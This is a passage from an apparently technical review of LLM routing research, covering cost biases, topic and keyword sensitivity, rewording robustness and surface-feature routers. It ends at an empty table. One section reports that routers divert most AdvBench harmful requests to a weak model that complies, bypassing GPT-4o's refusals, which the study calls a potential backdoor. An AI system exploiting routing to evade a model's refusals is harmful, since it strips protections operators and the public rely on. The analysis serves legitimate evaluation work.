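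The router *CARROT* predicts each model's chance of being right and the number of tokens its answer will use, converts the tokens to dollars, and picks the model with the best weighted combination of predicted accuracy and cost. Its designers did not use a fixed price per model because open-ended answers vary in length. Wang and colleagues argue that this design directly encourages a preference for short answers and that a version with a high cost penalty will probably show one. They infer this from the formula and did not test *CARROT* itself.

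The effect may have been small when *CARROT* appeared. In *Scout Before You Route*, Milios and Pal (2026) point out that *CARROT* found little benefit from predicting each query's cost, and that hardly any of the models it compared were reasoning models, which can write thousands of tokens before answering. With reasoning models, they found that a router that knew the true cost of every answer would spend 29% to 61% less on eight of nine datasets than one that priced each model at its median answer length, with no loss of accuracy. Their own cost predictions saved 9% to 33% on those datasets.

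These are real savings, so an operator has good reason to consider length. Calling this "hacking" is fair only if the score undervalues long answers. It may, because it counts a correct trivia answer and a correct 300-line program equally, although the person who asked for the program may have much more at stake. In that case, the problem is that the score treats all correct answers as equal, and ignoring their cost is an indirect way to correct it.

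Favouring short answers also favours easy questions, but more strongly in some subjects than in others. Milios and Pal measured how much of the variation in a model's answer length (on a logarithmic scale) was explained by a problem's difficulty, meaning how many of the other models failed it. Difficulty explained about half the variation on two sets of coding problems and one of competition mathematics, but less than a fifth on two broad sets of knowledge questions. A router that avoids long answers will therefore avoid hard mathematics problems more consistently than hard history questions.

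A router has to predict the answer's length from the prompt, and sometimes the wording is enough. BIG-Bench Extra Hard, for example, has 23 reasoning tasks, each with its own fixed instructions and answer format. Milios and Pal found that, on this benchmark, estimators using only the text predicted length as accurately as their own method, which uses the internal activations of a small language model. The text-only estimators did clearly worse than that method on several mathematics, coding and knowledge benchmarks. A cost-sensitive score therefore also rewards a router for learning prompt templates, even where they don't help predict which model will be right.

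### Routing by source under two cost measures

A query's source predicts the length of its answer well, so a router that recognises sources can save money without predicting correctness any better. Milios and Pal measured this saving on a mixture of their nine benchmarks. They gave two routers the same predictions of success, but one estimated each model's cost from its overall median answer length and the other from its median answer length on the query's benchmark. The second router spent 12.2% less for the same accuracy.

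Wang and colleagues looked for the same effect by comparing three policies at a range of budgets. The random policy mixed the two efficient models whose prices lay on either side of the budget. The source policy sent every query from a given benchmark to one model, chosen on training data. The difficulty policy knew each query's true difficulty and sent harder queries to stronger models. They ran the comparison once with realised costs, charging each answer what it actually cost, and once with uniform costs, charging every answer from a model that model's average cost.

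Source routing beat random routing at the two lowest budgets with realised costs, but tied or lost with uniform costs. Wang and colleagues conclude that much of its apparent advantage came from using the strong model for benchmarks with short answers.

The earlier example shows how the cost measure can reverse a ranking. If the short and long queries come from two benchmarks of 200 queries each, the strong model's average cost per answer is 10.5 cents.

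| Benchmark escalated | Extra correct answers | Realised cost | Uniform cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short answers | 40 | $2 | $21 |
| Long answers | 100 | $40 | $21 |

The short benchmark yields 20 extra correct answers per dollar of realised cost, compared with 2.5 for the long one. The order reverses under uniform cost, with 4.8 for the long benchmark and 1.9 for the short one. The realised figures match the operator's bill, while the uniform figures show which benchmark benefits more from each call to the strong model. That is closer to what people mean when they say a router should recognise hard questions.

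Knowing that costs are uniform isn't enough to tell whether routing by source is worse than routing by difficulty. Wang and colleagues tuned the difficulty policy on the evaluation queries and the source policy on separate training data, which gave the difficulty policy an advantage. Even so, source routing did better on SPROUT, the dataset released with *CARROT*. They suggest that the older models in SPROUT differ more in what they are good at. If so, a query's source helps predict which model to use as well as the cost.

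The argument explains what the usual score rewards, but it may not explain why a particular router behaves as it does. A router that had learned to optimise this score well would beat random routing at the same realised cost, and none of the commercial routers that Wang and colleagues audited did. Those routers may have learned the same tendencies from their training data, or because some features are easy to learn.

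### Whether to escalate questions that no model can answer

If every model on the roster will fail a query, leaving it with the weak model saves money without reducing accuracy, so ignoring difficulty is the right decision. Jitkrittum and colleagues call it wasteful to send a query to a second model that is no more likely to get it right. Damani, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) make a similar argument in *Learning How Hard to Think* about how many attempts a single model should get at each problem. They give extra attempts to the problems where these should help most, and suggest that a system might make no attempt at a hopeless problem and reply "I don't know".

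Some systems can decline a query. *Switchcraft* (Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues, 2026) describes a router for AI agents that call external software tools. When the router estimates that no model is likely to succeed, it calls none of them and returns the query to the agent, which can ask the user for clarification or call the most expensive model anyway. In testing, all eight models failed on the same 14.3% of queries. The router declined 9% of queries, including 57% of those that every model failed, so about nine in ten of its refusals were correct. *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (2025) reports a similar benefit in cascades. Letting the smaller models decline to answer raised the overall refusal rate by 4.1% on average, while cutting costs by 13.0% and errors by 5.0%.

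Hopeless queries are hard to recognise in advance. In the coding experiment by Damani and colleagues, the model failed every attempt at half of the problems. At high budgets, one version of their method did worse than giving every problem the same number of attempts. If it predicted a 1% success rate for a problem whose true rate was zero, that small error was enough for the method to give the problem a large share of the budget.

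Wang and colleagues accept that the standard score does not favour either of two models that both fail, but they argue that users would still prefer the more capable model to try, and would turn to it themselves if they knew a weaker one had answered. They call this value judgement a design choice and treat the correction built on it as optional for readers who disagree. Massa and Cristofanilli make the same choice without arguing for it, labelling the strongest model as the correct destination when no model on their roster solves a query.

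The reply is more persuasive for tasks where a wrong answer can still be useful. A strong model's failed proof may contain a helpful lemma, and pass-or-fail grading gives no credit for it. Wang and colleagues agree that partial credit could capture such differences, but think it is hard to assign. When a question has a one-word answer, a wrong answer from an expensive model is worth no more than one from a cheap model. They also predict that users would go back and ask the stronger model, which could be tested on a live service, but they offer no data on it.

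Much of the disagreement also concerns queries that are hard but not impossible. In the band experiment, for example, Opus 5 answered correctly on the hardest fifth about 28 percentage points more often than gpt-oss-20b. In the Rasch example, escalating a query of difficulty 4 raises the chance of success by 0.10, compared with 0.46 at difficulty 1. If both escalations cost the same, the harder query deserves priority only if a correct answer to it is worth more than about 4.6 times as much. That may be true of a medical or legal question and false of a puzzle, but a score that counts all correct answers equally never gives the harder query this extra value.

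## Tests that change the prompt: easy questions in technical subjects and added keywords

Researchers have to test a particular router's decisions directly to find out whether it relies on topic or wording. They can send it easy questions from subjects that are usually hard. A router that responds to escalation gain should leave these questions with the weak model, while one that responds to the subject will escalate them. Researchers can also edit a prompt and check whether the decision changes.

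### Easy questions about code and arithmetic

Kassem and colleagues tried both approaches in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, which they released in 2025 and published in March 2026 at EACL, a computational linguistics conference. They built a benchmark of 3,087 prompts called DSC, short for "Diverse, Simple, and Categorized". It includes four sets of deliberately simple technical questions:

- Simple code: short requests modelled on the opening chapters of a C textbook, such as sorting a list of three numbers in C#.
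- Easy LeetCode: 540 problems from the lowest difficulty level of LeetCode, a site for practising programming.
- Simple arithmetic: bare calculations, such as 61 × 18.
- SVAMP: 1,000 short arithmetic word problems.

The benchmark also contains simple factual questions, translation requests, harmful requests, the open-ended questions of MT-Bench, and a sample of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

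Kassem and colleagues call a query simple when the weak model answers it as well as the strong one, so its escalation gain is zero. They measure the share of each set that a router escalates:

share escalated = 100 × (queries sent to the strong model) / (all queries in the set)

For simple queries, the ideal share is therefore 0%.

Kassem and colleagues tested three of the routers that Ong and colleagues had built. Two are classifiers, one based on BERT and one on Llama 3 8B. The third, a matrix factorization router, learns a list of numbers for each model and scores how well that list matches the query's embedding. GPT-4o was the strong model, and Llama 3 8B or Mistral 7B was the weak one. The random router chose each model half the time. Kassem and colleagues also tested two commercial routers from Amazon's Bedrock service, one that chooses between Llama 3 8B and 70B and one that chooses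 between Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table gives the percentage of queries in each set that each router sent to the strong model.

| Router | Simple code | Easy LeetCode | Simple arithmetic | MT-Bench coding | MT-Bench mathematics | MT-Bench writing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matrix factorization | 100 | 99.8 | 100 | 75 | 100 | 20 |
| BERT classifier | 100 | 100 | 98 | 75 | 90 | 45 |
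| Llama 3 classifier | 92 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 100 | 55 |
| Random | 57 | 51 | 50 | 55 | 40 | 55 |
| Amazon, Llama models | 32 | 24 | 70 | 50 | 80 | 75 |
| Amazon, Claude models | 30 | 7 | 64 | 50 | 80 | 70 |

The three open routers sent 92% to 100% of the simple code, easy LeetCode problems and simple arithmetic to GPT-4o. The matrix factorization router also escalated all 1,000 SVAMP problems.

The matrix factorization router sent 87 of the 160 MT-Bench prompts (54%) to GPT-4o, close to the random router's half, but the share varied greatly by category. It escalated all 20 mathematics prompts and 18 of the 20 that ask for information from a text, but only 4 of the 20 writing prompts and 2 of the 20 humanities prompts. In the WildChat sample, it similarly escalated 42 of 44 requests to debug code and 38 of 39 logic and mathematics questions, but only 9 of 41 requests for ideas.

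The same router also favoured GPT-4o outside technical subjects, sending it 144 of 200 simple factual questions. Kassem and colleagues write that all the simple queries went to GPT-4o, but 56 of the factual questions did not.

All three routers escalated a larger share of the simple coding prompts to GPT-4o than of MT-Bench's more open-ended coding prompts. This comparison is weak because MT-Bench has only 20 coding prompts. The matrix factorization router escalated 75% of them, which means it left five with the weak model. That share is 100% in the paper's text but 75% in its table and chart. The text also describes 50 simple coding prompts and 50 simple arithmetic prompts, while a chart shows 100 of each. The chart is probably right about the coding prompts, since the random router could not have escalated exactly 57% of 50 prompts.

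Kassem and colleagues' figures for code don't support their conclusion that the commercial routers have the same limitations as the open ones. Amazon's routers escalated only 30% to 32% of the simple code and 7% to 24% of the easy LeetCode problems. They escalated 64% to 70% of the simple arithmetic, which looks wasteful, but they also escalated 70% to 75% of the writing prompts. They seem to have used the strong model for most things other than code, rather than singling out technical subjects.

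The coding results are also evidence against a simple tendency to escalate long prompts. A LeetCode problem is usually a paragraph or longer, while the simple coding requests fit on one line. Amazon's router for Claude models escalated 30% of the short requests but only 7% of the LeetCode problems. Difficulty doesn't explain this either, because even an easy LeetCode problem is usually harder than sorting three numbers. These results are for routers available in 2025, and later commercial routers may behave differently.

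### Whether the weak models could answer them

The open routers wasted money on these questions only if the weak model would have answered them as well as GPT-4o. Kassem and colleagues state that they made sure of this, but they do not report the weak models' scores. The assumption is safe for a request to join two words in JavaScript, but less safe for one of their arithmetic examples, 77 − 27 − 48 − 39 − 61, which takes four subtractions and ends below zero. A small model from 2023 or 2024 could easily get that wrong if it answered without working through the steps. A model with 8 billion parameters may also fail some of the LeetCode problems labeled "easy", since that label describes difficulty for human programmers.

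The routers may also escalate easy requests because of a fault in their training labels, which came from human votes and GPT-4's judgments. A router may be correctly predicting that voters would prefer GPT-4o's answer, even if both answers are right.

The measure can also hide some sensitivity to difficulty. Suppose a router gives simple arithmetic a score of 0.65 and hard mathematics a score of 0.75. With a threshold of 0.5, it escalates 100% of both and appears to ignore difficulty, although with a threshold of 0.7 it would escalate only the hard mathematics.

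Kassem and colleagues varied the threshold only on MT-Bench. Between thresholds of 0.6 and 0.8, the share of mathematics prompts sent to GPT-4o fell from 100% to 0%, so all 20 prompts must have had scores in that range. Raising the threshold enough to keep mathematics away from GPT-4o also sent prompts in other categories, such as roleplay, to the weak model. An operator who uses one threshold for all traffic therefore can't correct the preference for mathematics without affecting other subjects.

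The experiment doesn't show how the router ranked prompts within that range. If the hardest mathematics problems had the highest scores, the router would have been responding partly to difficulty. Testing this would require each prompt's score and both models' results on it, and Kassem and colleagues report neither.

In an appendix, they extended the test to five models, training a separate classifier for each one to identify the queries that model should answer. GPT-4o still received most of the queries. They take this as evidence that adding more models does not solve the problem, but give no figures.

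### Adding mathematical and coding words

Comparing subjects cannot show which part of a prompt a router is using, because coding questions differ from writing tasks in many ways. Editing the prompt comes closer to isolating the cause. Kassem and colleagues took prompts about writing, science and roleplay that had gone to the weak model, and added words related to mathematics or coding. They then measured the flipping rate, the share of prompts for which the router changed its decision:

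flipping rate = (prompts with a different decision after the edit) / (all edited prompts)

On average, an edit moved 98% of these prompts from the weak model to the strong one, GPT-4o. This is the strongest evidence in the study that topic keywords affect routing.

However, Kassem and colleagues do not list the words they added, how many they added to each prompt, or how many prompts they edited. The three categories have the same names as categories in MT-Bench, where the matrix factorization router had sent 43 prompts from those categories to the weak model. If the test used those 43 prompts, a rate of 98% would mean that 42 of them moved to the strong model.

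A flipping rate counts every change of model in the same way, so without the edited prompts, it is unclear whether the router made a mistake. For example, adding the loose words "theorem, integral, Python" to the request "Write a short poem about autumn" leaves the task the same, so a change of model would be an error. Changing the request to "Write a short poem about autumn that proves a theorem" makes the task harder, and GPT-4o might then be the better choice.

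Adding words also makes a prompt longer, and irrelevant text can raise a router's score, so the test does not fully separate the effect of keywords from that of length. A better test would add the same number of neutral words, such as "garden, Tuesday, spoon", to a second copy of each prompt. If the technical words changed 98% of the decisions and the neutral words changed 5%, length could explain only a small part of the effect. Removing technical words from mathematics questions would be another check. Running both models on the edited prompts would show whether the escalation gain had changed.

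### The nearest training examples

The preference for code and mathematics could come from the votes these routers were trained on. To examine this, Kassem and colleagues found the five training prompts whose embeddings were closest to each test query and checked whether those examples favoured the strong or the weak model.

The results are hard to interpret. For MT-Bench, Kassem and colleagues report a weak correlation, with 37 out of 87 samples for the strong model and "123 out of 73" for the weak one. The second fraction is impossible, but 87 and 73 are the numbers of MT-Bench prompts that the router sent to the strong and weak models, and both pairs add up to 160. Most likely, the nearest training examples favoured the strong model for 37 prompts and the weak one for 123. If so, the router sent at least 50 prompts to GPT-4o even though similar training examples favoured the weak model,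 so it was not simply copying its nearest examples. They report the same pattern for simple code and simple arithmetic.

In the 2025 version, Kassem and colleagues blamed an imbalance in the training data. They wrote that the data related to harmful requests, code and mathematics mostly favoured the strong model, and that confirming this would require sorting about 100,000 training examples by category. The published version omits this explanation. The explanation is plausible for code and mathematics, although the check of nearest examples does not clearly support it. It does not fit the harmful requests, which the matrix factorization router sent almost entirely to the weak model.

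### Where harmful requests went

The benchmark includes 50 plainly worded harmful requests from AdvBench, a set that researchers use to test whether models refuse. The matrix factorization router sent 4% of them to GPT-4o, the BERT classifier 8% and the Llama 3 classifier 48%. A chart in the paper gives a slightly different figure for the matrix factorization router, but it also shows that router sending nearly all the requests to the weak model.

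In Kassem and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o refused every plainly worded request and Mistral 7B complied with every one, as judged by a language model. These figures imply that a service using the matrix factorization router would comply with about 96% of the requests, compared with about 50% for a random router and none for GPT-4o alone. An operator who used the router to save money on other traffic would therefore lose most of GPT-4o's refusals, a protection they may have assumed was in place.

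Of the 48 harmful requests that the router sent to the weak model, 45 closely resembled examples in the training data. Kassem and colleagues call this a potential backdoor, a term that usually refers to behaviour planted on purpose. Ordinary voting could have the same effect without deliberate tampering, though the study does not test this explanation. A person who asks for something harmful may vote for the model that helps over the one that refuses, and that vote then becomes a training label in favour of the less cautious model.

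The risk depends on the weak model as well as the router. Amazon's router for Claude models sent only 10% of the harmful requests to the stronger model, and its router for Llama models sent 69%. Sending most of them to Claude 3 Haiku would be harmless if it refused them too, but Kassem and colleagues do not report whether it did. They found no similar concern with 200 prompts containing personal information, which the router divided fairly evenly between GPT-4o and the weak model.

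### Rewording a prompt without changing the task

A router that responds to a query's meaning should pick the same model when the wording changes. *RouterArena* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes this kind of robustness among the measures on its public leaderboard for routers. It defines robustness as the share of queries for which the router picks the same model before and after rewording.

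They took 420 queries, 5% of their dataset, and had GPT-4o rewrite them in four ways: paraphrasing, restructuring the grammar, replacing words with synonyms, and adding typing errors. They told GPT-4o to change nearly every content word in the synonym rewrites and to make the text barely decipherable in the typing-error rewrites. GPT-4o had to keep the length within 10% or 15% of the original. The scores below come from the version published at the ICLR conference in 2026, since the live leaderboard can change as researchers submit new routers.

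| Router | Models on its roster | Decisions unchanged after rewording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RouteLLM | 2 | 100% |
| GraphRouter | 10 | 94% |
| *CARROT* | 13 | 89% |
| RouterDC | 7 | 85% |
| Clustering router | 11 | 85% |
| Nearest-neighbour router | 11 | 83% |
| *IRT-Router*, first version | 21 | 61% |
| Not Diamond (commercial) | 26 | 56% |
| Azure Model Router (commercial) | not listed | 54% |
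| *IRT-Router*, second version | 21 | 49% |
| vLLM Semantic Router | not listed | 35% |

Lu, Liu and colleagues attribute the low scores of the vLLM router and both versions of *IRT-Router* to their BERT encoders, since earlier research had found BERT sensitive to small changes in wording. The vLLM router first sorts each query into a subject category and then picks the model with the best score for that category. Rewording a query leaves its subject the same, but the router changed its choice for 65% of the queries, so its classifier must often have assigned a different subject to the reworded version.

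A high score can also come from a router that barely reads the prompt. A router that always picks the same model scores 100%. More generally, if a router chooses between two models at random and picks the strong one with probability p, the expected share of unchanged decisions is

p² + (1 − p)²

This gives 50% when p is 0.5 and 90.5% when p is 0.95. A score of 90% is therefore impressive for a router that divides its traffic evenly, but not for one that nearly always uses the same model.

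RouteLLM's perfect score may be an example. One table in *RouterArena* lists its accuracy as 47.0%, almost the same as the 47.01% of its weak model, Mixtral 8x7B, alone. This suggests the router sent nearly every query to Mixtral. However, another table lists RouteLLM's accuracy as 62.2%, which would require many calls to GPT-4o. The two figures probably come from different thresholds, and Lu, Liu and colleagues do not state which threshold they used for the robustness test. If every original score was far below the threshold, rewording could have changed the scores without changing any decisions. The 100% score therefore doesn't contradict the 98% flipping rate that Kassem and colleagues found with a router of the same family.

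Low test scores also need careful interpretation. A router choosing among 26 models often has several that are almost equally suitable, so a tiny change in how it scores them can alter its choice without affecting the answer much. In *Routing Without Embeddings* (2026), even corrupting 30% of the characters in a prompt reduced the accuracy of a router based on simple text patterns by only 1.43 percentage points.

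The robustness score does not measure reliance on topic or length. A router that escalates every mathematics question would make the same decision after a paraphrase, because the question would still be about mathematics. A router that escalates long prompts would also score well, because the rewriting instructions kept the length nearly constant.

Huot, Kaisers and Lapata (2026), in *When is Routing Meaningful?*, ran a similar test at Google DeepMind. They added a fifth kind of edit, in which a language model put unrelated text before or after the prompt. In one example, a remark that the sky is blue comes before the original question about a sore throat. They tested several nearest-neighbour routers on RouterBench with a roster of 11 models, along with a "prompted" router, which asks a language model to choose from the roster. The prompted router kept its choice for 59% to 62% of queries,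 depending on the kind of edit. For every router, this share was about the same whether the edit was a typing error, a full paraphrase or added text.

Huot and colleagues reasonably infer that routing decisions do not depend on the surface features that a paraphrase would remove but a typing error would leave in place. But a router that ignored surface features altogether should have kept its choice almost every time, and the prompted router changed about two in five decisions after an edit as small as a typing error. Some of these changes may reflect close choices between similar models, and others may come from mistakes in the rewriting. One of their examples of a syntax change dropped the word "throat" from the question about a sore throat.

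Another experiment by Huot and colleagues offers better evidence that some routers rely on wording. They replaced the real models with 15 invented specialists, each always right on its own subject and always wrong on the others. Nearest-neighbour routers did well on the original questions, but their accuracy fell almost to chance after rewording. The edits were not supposed to change the subject, so the right specialist should have stayed the same. These routers must have depended heavily on something that the edits removed. It may have been the characteristic phrasing of each benchmark, because the subjects were defined by grouping benchmarks and sections of benchmarks. The prompted router, which had a description of each specialist, lost less than five percentage points of accuracy.

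### Length, formatting and dialect

No published test appears to vary only a prompt's length or only its formatting and then record whether the router escalates it. Huot and colleagues come closest for length, because they add text that leaves the task the same. But they report only how often the router's choice changed. If 40% of decisions changed, half of those could have moved to stronger models and half to weaker ones, with no overall effect on escalation. The additions in their examples are also only a sentence long, so they are weak evidence of how a router treats a prompt of several pages.

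A length test would add increasing amounts of neutral text to the same questions and measure the share escalated at each length. For formatting, a researcher could present the same request in identical words as a paragraph, a bulleted list and a list with headings. Either test should also run the models on every version, because long or badly arranged prompts can make a weak model more likely to fail, and the router might then be right to escalate them.

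The tests by Kassem, Lu, Huot and their colleagues do not isolate language or dialect either. The closest data are 49 translation requests from WildChat, and the three open routers sent 94% to 100% of them to GPT-4o. They differ from the other prompts in both task and language, so the routers may have responded to the word "translate", to the foreign text or to both. Separating these effects would require asking the same question in several languages, or in standard English and a dialect, and measuring each model's accuracy on every version. Without the accuracy figures, a higher escalation rate for one dialect could mean that the router is biased or that the weak model is less accurate in that dialect.

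## Tests that replace the text encoder with surface counts

Editing a prompt can show that a router reacts to a particular cue. Researchers can also build a router that receives only surface cues and measure how well it does. *Routing Without Embeddings*, by a group at Rice University, replaced the encoder with 128 simple features, such as the number of digits or capitalised words. Averaged over four benchmarks, this router was as accurate as the best neural router in the comparison.

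### Turning a language model's activations into text patterns

The researchers took their features from properties of text that a language model represents internally, rather than choosing them by hand. They then tried to measure those properties with a simple text search.

The researchers started with Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google. For every token, the model computes a long list of numbers, its activations, which are hard to interpret directly. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. These entries, called latents, are easier to interpret because each tends to be active on one kind of text, such as digits or a particular language. They used a published sparse autoencoder with 16,384 latents, each with a short description on the public site Neuronpedia.

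The researchers ran about 20,000 public documents through both networks. The documents were web pages, mathematics, code and chat, and none came from the routing benchmarks. A separate pattern for every latent would have taken a lot of computation, so they grouped latents whose activity was correlated across the documents into 128 families, with a median of 115 latents per family.

For each family, Claude Opus 5 then received the descriptions of the latents and the tokens most associated with them, and proposed three regular expressions, which are search patterns for text. Each came with a rule for turning the matches into a number, usually by counting them. In the paper's example, a family of latents related to numbers leads to a pattern for digits. In the prompt "Add 17 and 8." the pattern matches 1, 7 and 8, so the value of the feature is 3.

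Next, the researchers checked how well each pattern tracked its family. They ranked about 13,400 of the documents twice, once by the pattern's value and once by how often the family's latents were active, and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. Claude saw the scores and proposed three more patterns, and the researchers kept the best of the six. The average τ on held-out documents was 0.47, so the final patterns track the latents only moderately well.

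Finally, the researchers trained a router on the 128 features using Extra-Trees, a method that averages the predictions of a few hundred decision trees. Each tree divides the training prompts by a series of thresholds, for example at 12 digits and then at 40 words. The tree then predicts each model's score on a new prompt from the training prompts that fall on the same side of every threshold. The router picks the model with the highest predicted score, regardless of price.

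### What the patterns measure

Claude was told not to use ordinary content words, lists of topic vocabulary or word endings in the patterns. It could use punctuation, digits, capital letters, layout, alphabets and the fixed keywords of programming and markup languages. The features therefore measure a prompt's form. For example, "theorem" and "sausage" both have seven letters and produce the same features, so the router can't distinguish them.

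The form of a query is still a good clue to its topic. Backslashes and dollar signs suggest mathematical notation, while curly brackets and the word "import" suggest code. A router can use these features to recognise a programming question without processing the words programmers use to discuss their work.

Some of the 128 features are duplicates. Three of the patterns count digits in the same way, and five count capitalised words in the same way. All but four of the features are raw counts, so most of them grow with the length of the prompt, and several count words directly. The router therefore has good information about length, although the researchers did not test length by itself.

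### Removing the benchmark templates

A router that uses surface form could do well just because the prompt templates around benchmark questions can reveal their source. In EmbedLLM, one of the four benchmarks, every question from the multiple-choice test MMLU begins with a sentence introducing multiple-choice questions about a named subject and ends with "Answer:". A router could learn to associate this wording with a model that does well on MMLU and ignore the question itself. That wouldn't help in deployment, because real users don't write in benchmark templates.

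The researchers removed the templates before giving the text to any router, including the neural ones. EmbedLLM records where each query came from, so they could write separate rules for each source. They cut the opening instructions, the field labels and the closing "Answer:". Line breaks would also have revealed the source, because some sources had each answer option on its own line and others had everything in one paragraph. The researchers therefore put every EmbedLLM query on a single line and marked the options in the same way.

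The other three benchmarks do not label their sources. For these, one general procedure removed opening instructions, field labels and requests for a particular answer format. In one question, it cut several sentences of instructions, leaving only "The value of log 24 is:" and the options. Almost every query in NineBy30k had a template to remove, compared with about a third in the other two benchmarks.

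This cleaning removed only the most obvious clues. It left the questions, reading passages and answer options unchanged, so a router could still recognise a source by its long passages or foreign-language text. The description of the general procedure does not mention standardising line breaks. Questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test, still stood out after cleaning for their short lines and numbers. The researchers did not report accuracy with the templates left in, so it is unclear how much the templates would have helped.

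### Accuracy with and without an encoder

EmbedLLM includes 112 models, and the other three benchmarks include between 9 and 13 each. Lu and colleagues built NineBy30k for their own comparison of routers, and SPROUT is the dataset released with *CARROT*. The table gives the percentage score of the models that each router chose. All the routers use Extra-Trees and differ only in how they represent the prompt.

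| Representation of the prompt | EmbedLLM | NineBy30k | R2Bench | SPROUT | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None: always the best single model | 60.73 | 67.34 | 81.10 | 84.82 | 73.50 |
| MiniLM (sentence encoder) | 64.87 | 67.47 | 81.56 | 86.18 | 75.02 |
| Word and character frequencies | 65.60 | 68.23 | 81.99 | 86.99 | 75.70 |
| ModernBERT-large | 66.27 | 68.07 | 82.19 | 87.10 | 75.91 |
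| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 67.50 | 68.23 | 82.38 | 87.20 | 76.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.77 | 68.13 | 82.70 | 87.02 | 76.41 |
| 32 text patterns | 66.63 | 68.50 | 82.15 | 86.96 | 76.06 |
| 128 text patterns | 67.37 | 69.01 | 82.16 | 87.18 | 76.43 |

The 128 patterns reached a mean of 76.43% and the best neural encoder, Llama 3.1 8B, reached 76.41%, a difference far too small to rank them. Even 32 patterns did better than the sentence encoders, which are networks trained to give similar embeddings to texts with similar meanings.

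A larger encoder did not help much either. Seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, scored between 76.31% and 76.52%, each averaged over five training runs. The 128 patterns scored 76.41% under the same procedure. They took a median of 2.2 milliseconds per query on a CPU, compared with 19.5 milliseconds for the smallest Qwen encoder on a GPU, so the design is useful in practice regardless of what it implies about other routers.

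The sparse autoencoder improved the patterns but was not essential. When Claude wrote 128 patterns with no information about the latents, the router still scored 75.67%. Always using the best single model scores 73.50%, so these patterns gave about three quarters of the full procedure's improvement over that baseline.

Four routers that used a single pattern, built with different grouping methods, scored between 73.48% and 73.66%, about the same as always using the best single model. In these routers, all 16,384 latents form one family, and the pattern has to follow their total activity. That total grows with the number of tokens, so the best pattern was probably close to a measure of length. Length alone therefore seems to help little in choosing a model on these benchmarks, although it was quite informative in the translation experiment by Luo and colleagues.

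Two features of the comparison make a tie more likely. First, only about three points separate the best router from a rule that ignores the prompt, and Lu and colleagues found that the best routers on these four benchmarks and RouterBench scored 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle. Any method that captures the easy part of the problem will score near the top of such a narrow range. Second, SPROUT's queries include all of R2Bench's, so the mean covers fewer than four independent tests.

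The tie also depends on using decision trees, which suit counts because they can set a separate threshold for each one. With a nearest-neighbour router, the patterns scored 75.01% and Qwen2.5 0.5B scored 76.04%. Some of the sentence encoders did better with nearest neighbours than with trees. The use of trees may also explain the low score for word and character frequencies, because trees handle mostly rare features poorly and there are up to 60,000 of them here. The low score therefore does not show that topic words are less informative than punctuation.

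*LLMRank* (Agrawal and Gupta, 2025) presents another feature-based router, which uses readable features of each prompt that include its length, task type and estimated difficulty. The router scored 0.843 on RouterBench, compared with 0.812 for always using GPT-4. But it also received a text embedding, and the paper reports no results with either the features or the embedding removed, so it is unclear how much surface cues contributed.

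### Source recognition and surface features in embeddings

To find out why simple counts did so well, the Rice researchers first checked whether the router treated queries from the same source as similar. For each test query, they found the 20 other queries that most often ended up in the same branches of the router's decision trees, and counted how many came from the same source.

With the 128 patterns, 68.24% of these neighbours shared the query's source, compared with 68.09% for Qwen2.5 0.5B, 64.53% for the base version of ModernBERT and 49.81% for the sentence encoder E5. Random pairs would have matched 17.55% of the time. The four routers rank in the same order by accuracy. This would be expected if much of the benefit of routing came from recognising the source, but four routers are too few to establish that.

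Neighbouring queries also got more similar results from the models on the roster than random pairs did. Similarity, measured as 100% minus the average difference between two queries' scores, was 64.97% for the patterns and 65.48% for Qwen, compared with 57.74% for random pairs. Some of that similarity must come from the shared source, since a model that does well on one question from a benchmark tends to do well on others. The researchers did not repeat the calculation with only same-source neighbours, so these results don't establish whether the patterns separate hard questions from easy ones within a source.

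The E5 result also shows that an embedding can contain information that a router does not use. When the researchers found neighbours by embedding distance, without a trained router, 67.40% of E5's neighbours shared the query's source. After they trained decision trees on the same embeddings, the figure was 49.81%.

In a second analysis, they tested whether neural embeddings contain the 128 surface features. They trained a probe, a small network that tries to predict each feature's value from the embedding alone. They scored it by

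R² = 1 − (squared error of the probe) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

so that 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no improvement on the average. They gave more weight to the features that mattered most to the tree-based router.

R² was 0.820 for the smallest Qwen encoder and 0.848 for the largest, which has roughly 147 times as many parameters. With a simpler probe that could only take weighted sums, it rose from 0.612 to 0.751. Larger encoders make surface features easier to extract, but the smallest already contains most of them. The researchers suggest this may be why larger encoders barely improve routing. If routers mainly need surface information, an encoder with 0.5 billion parameters already supplies it.

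### Whether neural routers rely on the same cues

In the study, a router that used only a prompt's form matched the accuracy of these neural routers on these benchmarks. The neural routers themselves may not depend on form, because two routers can reach the same accuracy by using different information.

In the keyword test by Kassem and colleagues, adding mathematical or coding words to a prompt changed 98% of their routers' decisions. The pattern-based router can hardly respond to a word like "theorem" beyond counting one more seven-letter word. A neural router that changes its decision because of that word is using something the patterns do not measure, even if the two routers are equally accurate on a benchmark.

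The probes cannot settle the question either. They show that an embedding contains surface information, but as the E5 result shows, a router may not use it. A better test would remove from the embeddings everything that predicts the 128 features, then retrain the router. If accuracy fell to that of the best single model, the router needed surface information; if accuracy hardly changed, it could do without it. Researchers could also count how often the neural and pattern-based routers choose the same model, particularly on queries where form is misleading, but the study reports neither test.

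It also doesn't show how the patterns would do on unfamiliar traffic, since the training and test queries came from the same benchmarks. *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets* (2025) found that 63 linguistic features achieved more than 91% of the score of neural embeddings on one prompt-filtering task. But a similar set of 55 features transferred less reliably than sentence embeddings from one collection of prompts to another. The survey therefore recommends low-compute structural features for familiar traffic and semantic features when the traffic changes.

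The pattern-based router also had an easier task than many routers in use, because it chose the model most likely to be right, regardless of cost. An operator with a fixed budget needs to know which queries have the largest escalation gain, and the study does not measure how well surface counts predict that gain.

### Accuracy after rewording

A router that relies on punctuation and capital letters might fail when someone rephrases a question. To test this, the researchers had a language model reword every test query in the four ways used in *RouterArena*.

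| Representation of the prompt | Original | Spelling errors | Synonyms | Restructured | Paraphrased |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
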